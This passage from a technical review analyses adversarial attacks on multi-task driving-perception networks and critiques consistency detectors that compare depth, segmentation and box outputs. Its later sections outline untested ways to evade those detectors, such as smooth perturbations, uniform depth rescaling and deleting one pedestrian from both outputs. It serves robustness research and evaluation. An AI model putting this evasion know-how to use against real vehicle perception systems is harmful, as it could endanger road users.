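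None of these networks was trained or tested on road scenes. Ghamizi and colleagues left out Cityscapes because earlier work had found that networks for such segmentation datasets are weak even against attacks on a single task. That choice is reasonable for comparing many tasks, but it leaves the small gains that Mao and colleagues measured as most of the evidence on driving scenes.

### Marginal vulnerability

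To explain why some partners help and others hurt, Ghamizi and colleagues define a task's marginal vulnerability. Take a set of N attacked tasks and measure how much an attack can raise their combined loss. Then add one more task and measure again. The difference is the marginal vulnerability of the added task, which is negative if the addition helps. For equally weighted tasks and small perturbations, they prove that it is at most

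ε · ( E‖r_{N+1}‖ + max E‖rᵢ‖ )

where r_{N+1} is the gradient of the added task and the maximum covers the tasks already attacked. The number of tasks doesn't appear in this limit. What matters is how vulnerable the new task is and how vulnerable the worst of the existing ones is.

This is only an upper limit, and it is always positive, even when adding a task lowers the vulnerability. It is compatible with the theorem of Mao and colleagues and doesn't by itself prove that extra tasks do harm. The evidence for harm comes from experiments in which Ghamizi and colleagues trained a network on five tasks and attacked one task, then two, and so on. The combined vulnerability often rose, mostly when they added segmentation.

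Part of that jump may come from the units, since segmentation used a cross-entropy loss and the other tasks used an average absolute error, which are not on the same scale. The point about unequal gradients still holds, because the attack optimizes the same losses.

### Gains from re-weighting that disappeared

Ghamizi and colleagues tested a different kind of defence, changing the task weights during training. They trained two-task networks with weights that Taskonomy's creators had chosen for accuracy on clean images, and compared them with equally weighted networks.

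Re-weighting helped against PGD in all 20 pairs when the attacker targeted the main task, often by a lot. The vulnerability of depth fell from 5.74 to 1.25 with segmentation as the partner, and the vulnerability of occlusion edges fell from 19.29 to 5.50 with depth as the partner. Segmentation, which had done worse with every partner than alone, now did better with every partner.

They suspected that the weights had only weakened the gradients that PGD follows, as with the broken gradients that Athalye and colleagues exposed. They attacked again with Auto-PGD and with their own weighted gradient attack (WGD), which re-weights the heads at every step. Under Auto-PGD, the re-weighted depth network with segmentation as its partner scored 18.27, and the equally weighted one scored 17.17. Across the 20 pairs, re-weighting lowered the vulnerability in 11 cases, raised it in 8 and left one unchanged,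 which is about what chance would give. The defence did no better under WGD.

The figures in the tables also appear to be noisy. The two tables of Auto-PGD results give different values for the same single-task setting, such as 81.8 and 68.1 for occlusion edges, even though weights can't matter in a network with only one task. Differences of 10% or 20% between networks are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

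This result casts some doubt on the 90 out of 110. Mao and colleagues gave the second task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, chosen for its results under attack, and tested with PGD. Ghamizi and colleagues' re-weighted networks also looked better in every case under PGD, but the advantage vanished under stronger attacks. The two papers used different weights, and Mao and colleagues report that extra PGD steps made no further difference on Taskonomy. Still, their figure needs a test with Auto-PGD before anyone relies on it.

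### Attacks that balance the heads

An attack on all heads can fail because one head dominates the total loss. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked a network that weighted depth and segmentation equally. The relative vulnerability of depth was 5.74 when they attacked only the depth head, but 1.99 when they attacked both heads. The joint attack had mostly increased the segmentation loss, so depth looked more robust than it was.

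Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, designed an attack that avoids this. They start from the goal of raising each loss as much as possible relative to its current value. With η for the step size and β for a pattern of −1, 0 and 1 over the pixel values, the attacker chooses β to maximise the average over heads of

( Lᵢ(x + ηβ) − Lᵢ(x) ) / Lᵢ(x)

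For a small step, the numerator is approximately η times the product of β and the gradient of Lᵢ. The best pattern is then the sign of a weighted sum:

β = sign( Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(x) / Lᵢ(x) )

Zhang and colleagues describe this as an integer linear programme, but it can be solved in one line of code because each pixel value can be set separately. At every step, the attacker divides each gradient by the current loss. Any gradient-based attack can use the result in place of a single gradient.

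Suppose the segmentation loss is 2.0 and has a gradient of +6 at some pixel, while the depth loss is 0.1 and has a gradient of −0.5. The plain sum of the gradients is +5.5, so an ordinary all-heads attack raises the pixel, which lowers the depth loss. The balanced sum divides each gradient by its loss, giving 6/2.0 − 0.5/0.1 = −2, so the balanced attack lowers the pixel.

Dividing by the loss makes the attack independent of the loss's units, such as metres or centimetres. It also shifts effort to the heads that still work, because as the attack damages a head, that head's loss rises and its weight falls.

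WGD does the reverse, multiplying each head's gradient by how much that head's loss has grown so far, relative to the average. If the segmentation loss has tripled and the depth loss has grown by half, the weights are 1.33 and 0.67, and the search concentrates on the head it has already damaged more. Ghamizi and colleagues borrowed the rule from a method for balancing training, where losses fall and a large ratio marks a task that lags behind. Losses rise during an attack, so a large ratio marks a task where the attack is already ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack did more damage than WGD at every budget they tried and spread the damage more evenly.

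They tested on the indoor datasets NYUv2, which has three tasks (segmentation, depth and surface normals), and Taskonomy, from which they used five. Their networks ranged from fully separate ones to ones sharing the whole encoder. To combine results across tasks, they averaged the percentage by which each task's accuracy measures got worse. The figures below are for Auto-PGD at ε = 8 on the 256-level scale.

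| Dataset and network | Best attack on one head | Sum of losses | Balanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, separate networks | 75.6 | 58.3 | 87.6 |
| NYUv2, fully shared encoder | 133.5 | 67.4 | 108.6 |
| Taskonomy, separate networks | 245.3 | 279.3 | 270.3 |
| Taskonomy, fully shared encoder | 228.0 | 227.0 | 192.9 |

The balanced attack was usually the strongest. In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Zhang and colleagues counted 80 wins in 100 comparisons on NYUv2 and 53 in 60 on Taskonomy. But it lost in three of the four extreme cases in the table. On NYUv2 with a shared encoder, attacking depth alone gave the highest average, which can happen because depth error has no upper limit, so a very large error on that one head can raise the average. In a few settings with budgets of 10 or more, the balanced attack and the plain sum did about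 equally well. An evaluator should run the balanced attack, the plain sum, and attacks on each head.

Like mAP, an average of this kind can't show how often all the heads fail on the same image or whether their wrong outputs agree.

### Transfer through a shared encoder

Heads that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues measured transfer by attacking one head and dividing the average damage to the other heads by the damage to the target. On NYUv2, they compared six networks that shared from zero to all five encoder layers.

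| Head attacked | Transfer with no shared layers | Transfer with all layers shared |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Attacks on every head transferred more as the heads shared more of the encoder, but some still transferred much less than others. Even with a fully shared encoder, an attack on depth did only 15% as much damage to the other heads as it did to depth. Sobh and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in their driving network, where attacking segmentation hurt object detection far more than attacking detection hurt segmentation.

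Low transfer helps a consistency detector, but Chen and colleagues found that even high transfer doesn't necessarily make the wrong outputs match. A shared encoder may still give an informed attacker a single place to push every head towards the same false scene. The transfer figures don't measure this, because the attacks weren't aimed at a particular scene.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing improves accuracy but reduces robustness. Their evidence that sharing increases transfer is good, but their evidence that it makes the whole system easier to damage is mixed. On NYUv2, the balanced attack's score rose from 87.6 for separate networks to 108.6 for a fully shared one. However, the highest score among the eight networks in their main comparison was 122.5, for a network that shared very little (61 million weights, compared with 64 million for separate networks).

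On Taskonomy the trend reversed. The balanced attack's score fell from 270 with separate networks to 193 with a fully shared encoder. This is partly because the balanced attack worked badly on the shared network, but the score still falls from 282 to 231 if we use the strongest attack on each network, including attacks built on ordinary PGD.

Separating the networks removes most of the accidental transfer between them, but an attacker with the weights of every network can still attack them all by summing their gradients. Zhang and colleagues also added their balancing to Auto-SAGA, an attack designed for several independent networks at once. On the three separate NYUv2 networks, this raised the average damage from 71% to 89%.

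### Tasks that do help

Extra tasks can still add some robustness if the defender chooses them well. In Ghamizi and colleagues' tests, pairing surface normals with segmentation lowered the vulnerability of normals by 31% under PGD, 32% under Auto-PGD and 28% under WGD. This gain barely changes under stronger attacks, which makes it much more credible than the gains from re-weighting. They conclude that every main task has at least one partner that helps, even under the stronger attacks. Their tables for equally weighted networks support this for depth and normals, but not for occlusion edges under Auto-PGD.

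Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for quicker ways to predict which partner tasks help. Results from a small encoder (ResNet-18) correlated at 0.94 with those from a larger one (ResNet-50), and accuracy on clean images correlated at 0.98 with robustness. Results after a third of the training correlated at only 0.55 with the final results. The two high correlations may overstate how well these shortcuts work. Relative vulnerability is below 1 for segmentation and above 10 for occlusion edges, so a correlation that pools all the tasks could be very high even if the predictions rank the partners for any one task badly.

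*GAT* (2023), short for guided adversarial training, combines chosen extra tasks with adversarial training. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it raised the classifier's AUC under attack from 50% to 83%. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.2% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50, outperforming eight other adversarial training methods. But the extra tasks serve to protect one main task, and GAT does not establish whether their own outputs withstand an attack. That matters if a consistency detector compares those outputs with the main one.

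Zhang and colleagues tested all the heads after adversarial training. They trained networks with a shared encoder on NYUv2 using images from five attacks, and then ran five attacks on each network. Without this training, the average damage ranged from 47% for an attack on segmentation to 106% for an attack on depth. With it, no attack did more than 30% damage, and the two best training methods kept the damage below 17%.

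Those two methods used the plain sum of losses and the balanced attack, and their results under the balanced attack were nearly equal, at 16.62% and 16.64%. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack beat the others by up to 18.65 percentage points on these hardened networks, but that lead was over an attack on the normals head alone. Its lead over the plain sum was between 0.5 and 3.5 points. When defending a network with several heads, training on attacks that cover all of them seems to matter much more than the exact weighting.

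## Attacking the edge agreement between depth and segmentation

An all-heads attack does not require the wrong outputs to agree with one another. Klingner and colleagues added that requirement when they tested their own consistency detector, which monitors a network with a depth head and a segmentation head on a shared encoder. Their attack tried to ruin both outputs without triggering the detector, but it set off about as many alarms as an attack that made no attempt to evade it. They concluded that the detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge", but their tables contradict this at small budgets. At larger budgets, several faults in the attack could explain its failure just as well as a robust detector could.

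### Three edge maps and a vote

The check relies on the outlines of objects. Where a parked car meets the road, the colour usually changes, the label switches from "car" to "road" and the distance jumps. The detector looks for edges by comparing neighbouring pixels in the image, the depth map and the label map:

- An image edge is the difference in colour, averaged over the three colour channels.
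- A depth edge is the difference in inverse depth (one divided by the distance), after dividing all the inverse depths by their mean.
- A segmentation edge is 1 if the two pixels have different labels and 0 if they have the same label.

The detector then compares the three edge maps in pairs using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how well small windows of two images match in brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical maps score 1. Each pair has its own threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when at least two of the three scores fall below their thresholds.

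Even clean images score far below 1 on edge agreement. On KITTI, the average score was 0.21 between image and segmentation, 0.36 between image and depth, and 0.44 between segmentation and depth. Shadows and surface textures create image edges that don't appear in the depth map or the labels. An attacker therefore only has to match the scores of a clean image, and only on two of the three pairs.

### The joint loss

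The attacker changes the image to increase

J_adv = J_depth + J_seg − μ̃ · J_con

J_seg is the cross-entropy between the predicted and correct labels, so it rises as the segmentation gets worse. J_depth rises as the depth map gets worse. The network learned depth from video by using its depth map to rebuild each frame from the frames just before and after it. J_depth measures the mismatch between the rebuilt frame and the real one, so it doesn't use true distances.

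J_con is 1 minus the average similarity of the three pairs of edge maps, so it is large when the edges disagree. The term has a minus sign because the attacker wants the edges to agree. The weight μ̃ serves the same purpose as λ in the general joint loss.

Klingner and colleagues had already used J_con as an extra training term, so that the network's outputs would follow the edges of clean images more closely. This made the detector more sensitive. Against FGSM with ε = 8 on KITTI, it caught 97% of attacked images when the network was trained with J_con and 70% when it was not.

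### Detection rates by budget

The table gives detection rates (%) at a 5% false alarm rate. The budget ε is the root-mean-square change on the 256-level scale. The first five rows for each dataset are PGD attacks, and the Gaussian noise is random rather than adversarial.

| Images | Attack | ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Segmentation only | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
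| KITTI | Depth only | 5 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | Both heads | 6 | 6 | 26 | 74 | 98 | 93 |
| KITTI | Both heads and edges, μ̃ = 0.01 | 5 | 7 | 28 | 76 | 99 | 93 |
| KITTI | Both heads and edges, μ̃ = 1 | 5 | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 | 94 |
| KITTI | Orthogonal gradient descent | 6 | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 | 100 |
| KITTI | Gaussian noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation only | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
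| Cityscapes | Depth only | 6 | 23 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Both heads | 9 | 39 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Cityscapes | Both heads and edges, μ̃ = 0.01 | 9 | 36 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Cityscapes | Both heads and edges, μ̃ = 1 | 11 | 38 | 83 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Orthogonal gradient descent | 11 | 37 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Gaussian noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

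Adding the edge term made no clear difference to detection. At ε = 8 on KITTI, the detector caught 74% of images from the attack on both heads without the edge term, 76% with the term at the smaller weight and 77% at the larger one. The KITTI test set has 200 images, so a rate of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to distinguish these three rates. Klingner and colleagues also say that attacking both heads improves detection compared with attacking one, but the differences from the segmentation-only attack are just as small and go in both directions.

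The orthogonal attack did slightly better than plain PGD at ε = 8 on KITTI (62% caught, compared with 71% for PGD) and slightly worse at ε = 4 on Cityscapes (89%, compared with 85%). Since this attack had beaten several detectors for image classifiers, the paper presents its failure here as evidence for the detector's design. But every attack used the standard settings from its original paper, and the orthogonal attack has no standard setting for which gradient to use against a check that contains an argmax. The result is weak evidence unless the attack used a good substitute for that gradient.

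The detection rate depended far more on the dataset than on the type of attack. At ε = 4, the detector caught 83% of images from the joint attack with weight 1 on Cityscapes and 28% on KITTI. The segmentation head was trained only on Cityscapes labels, so its label maps are probably cleaner there, which would allow tighter thresholds. If so, the KITTI figures are a better guide to how the detector would do on unfamiliar streets.

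Klingner and colleagues suggest that the joint attack fails because making the outputs wrong conflicts with keeping them consistent with the image, which makes the optimisation hard. Changing the image also changes one of the three things the detector compares, so a step that improves the agreement at one moment may spoil it at the next. Klingner and colleagues cite *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* in support, but its theorem covers all-heads attacks with no consistency term.

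### Small perturbations get past the detector

The claim that nobody can fool the detector is false at small budgets, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. At ε = 2 on KITTI, the detector caught 5% of images from the segmentation-only attack, no better than its false alarm rate on clean images. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD with ε up to 4 can fool the network "to a large degree" without being detected. They also soften the claim in their conclusions, writing that a white-box attacker cannot "easily" fool the detector.

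The paper gives no joint success rate, so we can't tell from the table how often an attack both ruined the outputs and escaped detection. At ε = 4 on KITTI, the joint attack with weight 1 raised no alarm on 72% of images. If the outputs were wrong on 90% of the attacked images, the joint success rate would be between 62% and 72%.

The paper reports that the detector reliably catches everything from ε = 8 upwards, and suggests that it could handle large perturbations while more robust training handles the rest. But on KITTI the detector missed 29% of the segmentation-only attacks at ε = 8 and 38% of the orthogonal ones. It also missed 88% of images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

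Robust training does not reliably protect against the small perturbations either. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, attacked adversarially trained segmentation networks with ten different attacks at an l∞ budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. Networks trained on half clean and half attacked Cityscapes images fell to an mIoU of almost zero. One of the better networks, trained only on attacked images, kept an mIoU of about 21 under attack, but its mIoU on clean images was 33, compared with 67 for a normally trained network of the same design.

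### Signs that the attack was weak

The detection rate for the joint attack on KITTI rises from 5% at ε = 1 to 94% at ε = 32. But an attacker with a budget of 32 can still use a perturbation of size 4, which would trigger an alarm on at most 28% of images. The attacker would give up only whatever extra damage a larger perturbation would do. The high rates at large budgets therefore apply to an attack that uses its full budget, and are not a lower bound on how often the detector would catch a sensible attacker.

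Knowledge of the detector didn't help the attack, which is another warning sign. The edge term should reduce the number of alarms, but perhaps also the damage to the outputs. If the two goals conflict strongly, raising the term's weight should lead to fewer alarms and more accurate outputs. Klingner and colleagues compared the weights by detection rate alone, which barely changed when they made the weight 100 times larger. This suggests that the term had too little influence at either weight.

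The sizes of the losses make this plausible. J_con is 1 minus an average similarity, so in practice it can't change by much more than 1 during the search. Cross-entropy has no such limit. If the probability of a pixel's correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss rises by 4.6, although the label was already wrong. The attacker can keep gaining from such pixels while the edges agree less and less. When Chen and colleagues attacked their own check on boxes and masks, they gave the consistency term up to 199 times the weight of the perception losses. The two papers' losses have different scales, but a sweep of the consistency weight that stops at 1 looks much too short.

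Even a large weight might not have worked, because J_con only approximates the detector's check. The detector computes segmentation edges from final labels, which have no usable gradient, so J_con uses class probabilities instead. It computes the edge between two pixels as the absolute difference in their probabilities, averaged over the classes. This approximates the real edges well when the network is confident but poorly when it is not. The two pairs of pixels below show the problem, assuming the 19 Cityscapes classes.

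| Left pixel | Right pixel | Detector's edge | Stand-in edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| car 0.51, road 0.49 | car 0.49, road 0.51 | 1 | 0.002 |
| car 0.99, road 0.01 | car 0.51, road 0.49 | 0 | 0.051 |

The stand-in's value is 24 times higher for the pair without an edge than for the pair with one. Attacks push many pixels into this uncertain range, so J_con may be least accurate where the attacker needs it most. An attacker could instead use BPDA with the class probabilities as the smooth replacement.

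J_depth has a similar weakness. On a plain stretch of road, a wrong distance maps to a different patch of the same grey asphalt in the neighbouring frame, so the rebuilt frame still looks right and the depth can be far off without raising the loss. An attacker with a reference depth map, such as the network's own output on the clean image, could push the prediction directly away from that map.

The choice of attack also matters, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. On one adversarially trained Cityscapes network, Halmosi and colleagues found that the weakest of their ten attacks reduced the average mIoU per image only from 50 to 45, while the strongest reduced it to 0.6.

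### How much of the alarm is noise

At ε = 4, the detector flagged Gaussian noise more often than any attack in the table, with detection rates of 49% on KITTI and 99% on Cityscapes. Perturbation size may explain part of the difference, since Gaussian noise uses its full root-mean-square budget and PGD may not. Noise also degrades the outputs somewhat, and a warning about a noisy image can be useful. But these alarms can't depend on an attacker's failure to coordinate the two heads, because random noise isn't optimized against either one.

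The image itself is the more likely cause. If neighbouring pixels on a smooth road differ by 1 or 2 levels and a perturbation randomly moves every pixel up or down by 8, half of all neighbouring pixels shift by 16 levels relative to each other, which fills the image edge map with false edges. Two of the three pairs of edge maps include the image, and two low scores are enough to trigger an alarm.

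Klingner and colleagues also tested simpler detectors that compare just one output with the image. On Cityscapes under FGSM, the average detection rate over the six budgets was 73% with depth alone, 67% with segmentation alone, and 75% with the full detector. Most of the detector's power therefore seems to come from comparing an output with the image, and the second output adds little against this attack.

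An informed attacker could restrict the search to perturbations that vary slowly across the image, because these barely change its edges. Brightening a whole image by 10 levels gives ε = 10 but leaves every edge unchanged, except where pixels reach the maximum value. A perturbation that rises smoothly from −8 to +8 across 64 pixels changes the difference between neighbouring pixels by a quarter of a level. Carlini and Wagner used a similar restriction to evade one detector, leaving the border of the digit images alone. Smooth perturbations probably do less damage for their size, and no published test shows whether they can do enough to fool this network.

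### Errors that keep the edges in place

The joint loss rewards any error at any pixel, so it tends to produce a speckled label map full of false edges, which conflicts with edge agreement. The conflict may be much smaller for an attacker who wants one particular error, such as a missing truck or a wrong distance. The arguments below follow from the detector's formulas, and nobody appears to have tested them.

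Some large segmentation errors don't change the edges at all, because an edge only marks where neighbouring labels differ, whatever those labels are. An attacker can turn "road" into "sidewalk", "sidewalk" into "road" and "car" into "vegetation" without changing the edge map, as long as neighbouring regions still have different labels.

The depth edges have a similar blind spot. If the network multiplies every distance by s, every inverse depth is divided by s, and so is the mean. Writing η for inverse depth,

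(η/s) / mean(η/s) = η / mean(η)

A network that doubles every distance, so that a truck 20 metres away appears at 40 metres, therefore produces the same depth edges as before. Wong and Cicek (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, caused an error of this kind. They made a whole scene appear 10% closer by changing each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 of the 256 levels. They had no consistency detector to evade, and the perturbation itself would disturb the image edges. The harm also depends on how the car sets the scale of its depth estimates, because a network that learns depth from a single camera's video can't know absolute distances. A car that recalculates the scale in every frame, for instance from the known height of the camera above the road, would correct most of a uniform error.

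Removing or moving one vehicle changes the edges only near that vehicle. Wong and Cicek erased a car from a predicted depth map while preserving the rest of the scene, and one of the target maps in Xiao and colleagues' segmentation attacks showed a road without cars. An attacker would need one perturbation that does both. If it succeeded, the segmentation and depth edges would still agree with each other, and they would only agree less with the image, because the photograph still shows the vehicle's outline.

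For a single vehicle, the conflict of goals exists but is small. Suppose the vehicle covers 60 by 40 pixels of a 192 by 640 image. The original SSIM compares windows of 11 by 11 pixels, and about 2,000 of the 122,880 windows touch the vehicle's outline. Even if the similarity in all of them fell from 1 to 0, the image average would fall by only 0.016. Moving the vehicle disturbs the windows around both the old and the new outline, which doubles the drop to about 0.033. A drop this small would trigger an alarm only if the image's scores were already close to their thresholds.

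Small objects change the edge scores least, and Halmosi and colleagues found that they are also the easiest to erase. Under attack, one adversarially trained network had an mIoU of 33 when they calculated it the usual way, by pooling the pixels of each class over the whole dataset. When they calculated it for each image and averaged the results, it was 13, because the attacks deleted small objects and left large ones mostly intact.

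Klingner and colleagues note that their detector may do worse when a perturbation affects only part of the image, because it scores the image as a whole. They suggest applying it to patches instead. A missing truck would then greatly change the score of its patch, and the attacker couldn't easily hide this, since a small perturbation can't remove the truck's outline from the photograph. However, more patches mean more chances of a false alarm. If the detector scored 60 patches at a 5% false alarm rate each, and their errors were independent, it would raise an alarm on 95% of clean images. Keeping the total at 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.085% per patch, and so a much stricter threshold. Using patches also doesn't help detect wrong labels or rescaled distances that leave the edges in place.

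### Later work on the detector

Later papers have criticised the detector without attacking it. Halmosi and colleagues describe this kind of check as useful in practice but not a "hard" defence, because an attacker can mislead several tasks at once. They don't test such an attack on the edge check. Chen and colleagues repeat the concern about local perturbations to justify comparing individual objects instead of whole edge maps. They don't run the edge check for comparison, and they leave combining depth and segmentation to future work.

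No one seems to have published an attempt to break or reproduce the detector, although Klingner and colleagues have released code. A useful re-test would test the edge term alone, use weights well above 1, push both heads toward the same false scene, and report a joint success rate.

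## Attacking the match between boxes and masks

The box–mask check of Chen and colleagues compares individual objects, so it should detect local errors that the edge check misses. They attacked it using knowledge of how it works and concluded that it is effective against such an attack. But their attack was weak in several ways, and the check can miss a pedestrian who disappears from both the boxes and the masks.

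### How the score counts matches

A box and a mask match if they overlap enough, for instance with an intersection over union above 0.5, and have the same label. The consistency detector compares the object detector's boxes with the boxes that the segmentation network reports with its masks. It doesn't use the masks' pixels, so an attacker could distort a mask freely as long as its box stayed in place.

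If the object detector reports N_det objects, the segmentation network reports N_seg, and M pairs match, the consistency score C is a harmonic mean:

C_det = M / N_det

C_seg = M / N_seg

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

With 8 boxes, 12 masks and 6 matches, C_det is 0.75, C_seg is 0.5 and C is 0.6. The formula for C simplifies to 2M / (N_det + N_seg), which here is 12/20.

The harmonic mean drops sharply when one network reports far more objects than the other. Suppose an attack makes the object detector report 100 boxes while the segmentation network still finds the 5 real objects, each of which matches a box. C_seg is then 1 and C_det is 0.05, so their harmonic mean is about 0.10, compared with an ordinary average of 0.53.

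### Why similar networks made the best pairs

Chen and colleagues combined six object detectors with five segmentation networks into 30 pairs. They attacked each of the 11 networks separately on 1,000 images from BDD100K, using 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255 to raise the network's classification and box-position losses.

Perturbations transferred best between networks with similar encoders, as in the tests on shared encoders described earlier. An attack on Faster R-CNN, an object detector, with a ResNet-50 encoder cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network with the same encoder, from 19.8 to 1.5. The same attack cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a transformer encoder, a different kind of network, only from 31.8 to 17.0.

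Pairs of similar networks were still the easiest to protect, because the two networks failed in different ways. The attack on Faster R-CNN made it report many more false objects than Mask R-CNN did, especially riders and motorcycles. The AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs and above 95% for most.

Dissimilar networks may make weaker pairs because they agree less on clean images. Mask2Former, the segmentation network in some of the weakest pairs, reports many false objects even without an attack. Chen and colleagues give a less likely explanation, that a perturbation transfers poorly between dissimilar networks and so leaves their outputs more consistent. This is hard to accept because the outputs should disagree if one network fails and the other still works. In the pair used for their adaptive attack, the perturbation aimed at segmentation left the object detector with an mAP of 18.2 out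 of 29.8, and the consistency score was only 0.06.

*Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* describes an earlier detector for image classifiers that also compares two models, but it relies on the two having different architectures, so that one attack affects them differently. The advice to choose similar networks is based on attacks that targeted one network and ignored the other. An informed attacker might prefer similar networks, because a perturbation that pushes one towards a particular false scene may push the other the same way. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that separate encoders may be more secure.

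The paper doesn't appear to have tested its adaptive attack on the similar pairs of networks it recommends. The accuracy figures for the attack match a different pair, a RetinaNet object detector with a transformer encoder and a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50.

### Three levels of attack

Chen and colleagues compared attacks on one network, on both networks, and on both networks with an added term for agreement. They call the second a "joint attack", but it has no term for the detector, so it is an all-heads attack. The third is a joint attack in the full sense. It raises

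β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

where L_det and L_seg are the two networks' losses and L_con is the cosine similarity between their raw object proposals. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The weight β sets how much the attacker cares about agreement.

| Attack | Object detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Mean consistency score |
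|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Object detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both networks | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both networks and agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Attacking both networks more than tripled the score compared with attacking one, even though the loss did not reward agreement. Adding the agreement term raised the score further, to 0.52, which means that 52% of the objects match if the two networks report equal numbers of them.

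Chen and colleagues varied β but don't say which value produced the last row. Higher values moved the scores of attacked images closer to those of clean images and lowered the AUC. At β = 0.995, the 199-to-1 weighting mentioned earlier, the AUC was still 0.95.

### Why the score rose only part of the way

One reason is that the stand-in loss, L_con, uses the proposals from before box suppression, while the real score depends on boxes that survive suppression and a confidence threshold. Chen and colleagues don't specify which numbers they compare or how they match proposals between the two networks. Suppose they compare confidences, both networks have proposals at the same four places, and an object counts as reported when its confidence is above 0.5.

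| Object detector's confidences | Segmentation network's confidences | Cosine similarity | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.72 | 1 |

In the first row, the stand-in is perfect, but one network outputs four objects and the other outputs none. In the second row, both networks output only the first object and the detector measures full agreement, but the stand-in is lower. An attacker who follows this loss may use much of the budget on changes that don't affect the score.

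The fixed weight is another problem. Even with the agreement term, the object detector lost 96% of its mAP and the segmentation network lost 86%. A car is in danger long before that, so the attack wasted part of its perturbation on unnecessary damage. The AUC also kept falling as β rose, so the best β for the attacker may lie above 0.995. Chen and colleagues didn't report a selective or orthogonal attack, which could have stopped attacking the perception networks once their outputs were wrong.

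The choice of goal probably matters most. Chen and colleagues raised each network's training loss, which tends to produce a flood of false objects. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested several goals for attacks on object detectors. Raising the detector's loss on its original output made it report many false objects, while lowering its loss for an empty output made the objects disappear. Both attacks took 10 steps at ε = 0.031. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the first cut one detector's mAP from 83.4 to 1.4, and the second cut it to 0.3.

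Against a check that compares boxes with masks, an attacker who adds many false objects avoids an alarm only if most of the false boxes overlap false masks with the same label. If the attacker instead removes every object, there are no boxes or masks to compare and the score is 0/0. Chen and colleagues give no rule for this case. If the software returned 1, an attacker could do this without raising an alarm, but if it returned 0, every empty road would cause a false alarm.

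An attacker would avoid the flood by pushing both networks towards the same false scene, as suggested earlier for several heads. The target could be the clean output with one pedestrian removed, and the attacker might not need an agreement term or β.

### What an AUC of 0.95 leaves open

Chen and colleagues say in their main text that the 0.95 shows the defence is effective against the adaptive attack. But in the caption to the ROC curves, they say it indicates "space to improve our loss function design", meaning the attacker's loss. The caption is closer to what the experiment supports. They also list consistent attacks on several tasks as future work.

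They give no detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate for this attack, although Klingner and colleagues, whose work they build on, had reported detection at 5% false alarms. The AUC alone doesn't determine that rate, but if the scores of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves with the same spread, the detector would catch roughly 75% of attacks at 5% false alarms, 50% at 1% and 22% at 0.1%. At the detector's 20 frames per second, even a 0.1% false alarm rate means one false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Real scores can't exceed 1 and probably don't follow bell curves, so the true detection rates could be higher or lower.

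They don't give a joint success rate either. An mAP of 1.2 suggests that most attacked images contain serious errors. If so, the joint success rate would be close to the share of images that raise no alarm, which is about 25% at a 5% false alarm rate under the bell-curve assumption. The attack's designers think they could improve it.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with RobustDet, a defence that changes an object detector's filters depending on whether the image looks attacked, also favours their consistency detector. They report a 99.9% detection rate for their own method and 19% for RobustDet. The 19% is the share of attacked images on which RobustDet's output still agreed well enough with the true labels. But they attacked RobustDet directly, while the consistency detector faced a perturbation made for one of its two networks. A fair comparison would use the joint attack on the consistency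 detector.

Most of their tests used a large perturbation budget, which makes detection easier, and they report that the AUC falls as ε shrinks. When Faster R-CNN was paired with Mask R-CNN, an attack on the object detector at ε = 4/255 still cut its mAP from 30.2 to 18.7. An attacker who needs only a few errors may therefore do better with a smaller perturbation, as is also the case against the edge check.

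### Deleting one pedestrian from both outputs

A more basic weakness of the formula is that it does not penalize errors shared by both networks. No published experiment appears to have tested this weakness on this detector. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects, so the score is 20/20 = 1. If an attacker deletes one pedestrian from both outputs and changes nothing else, there are nine boxes, nine masks and nine matches, and the score is 18/18 = 1. The score also stays at 1 if the attacker adds a false pedestrian to both outputs or relabels a truck as a car in both.

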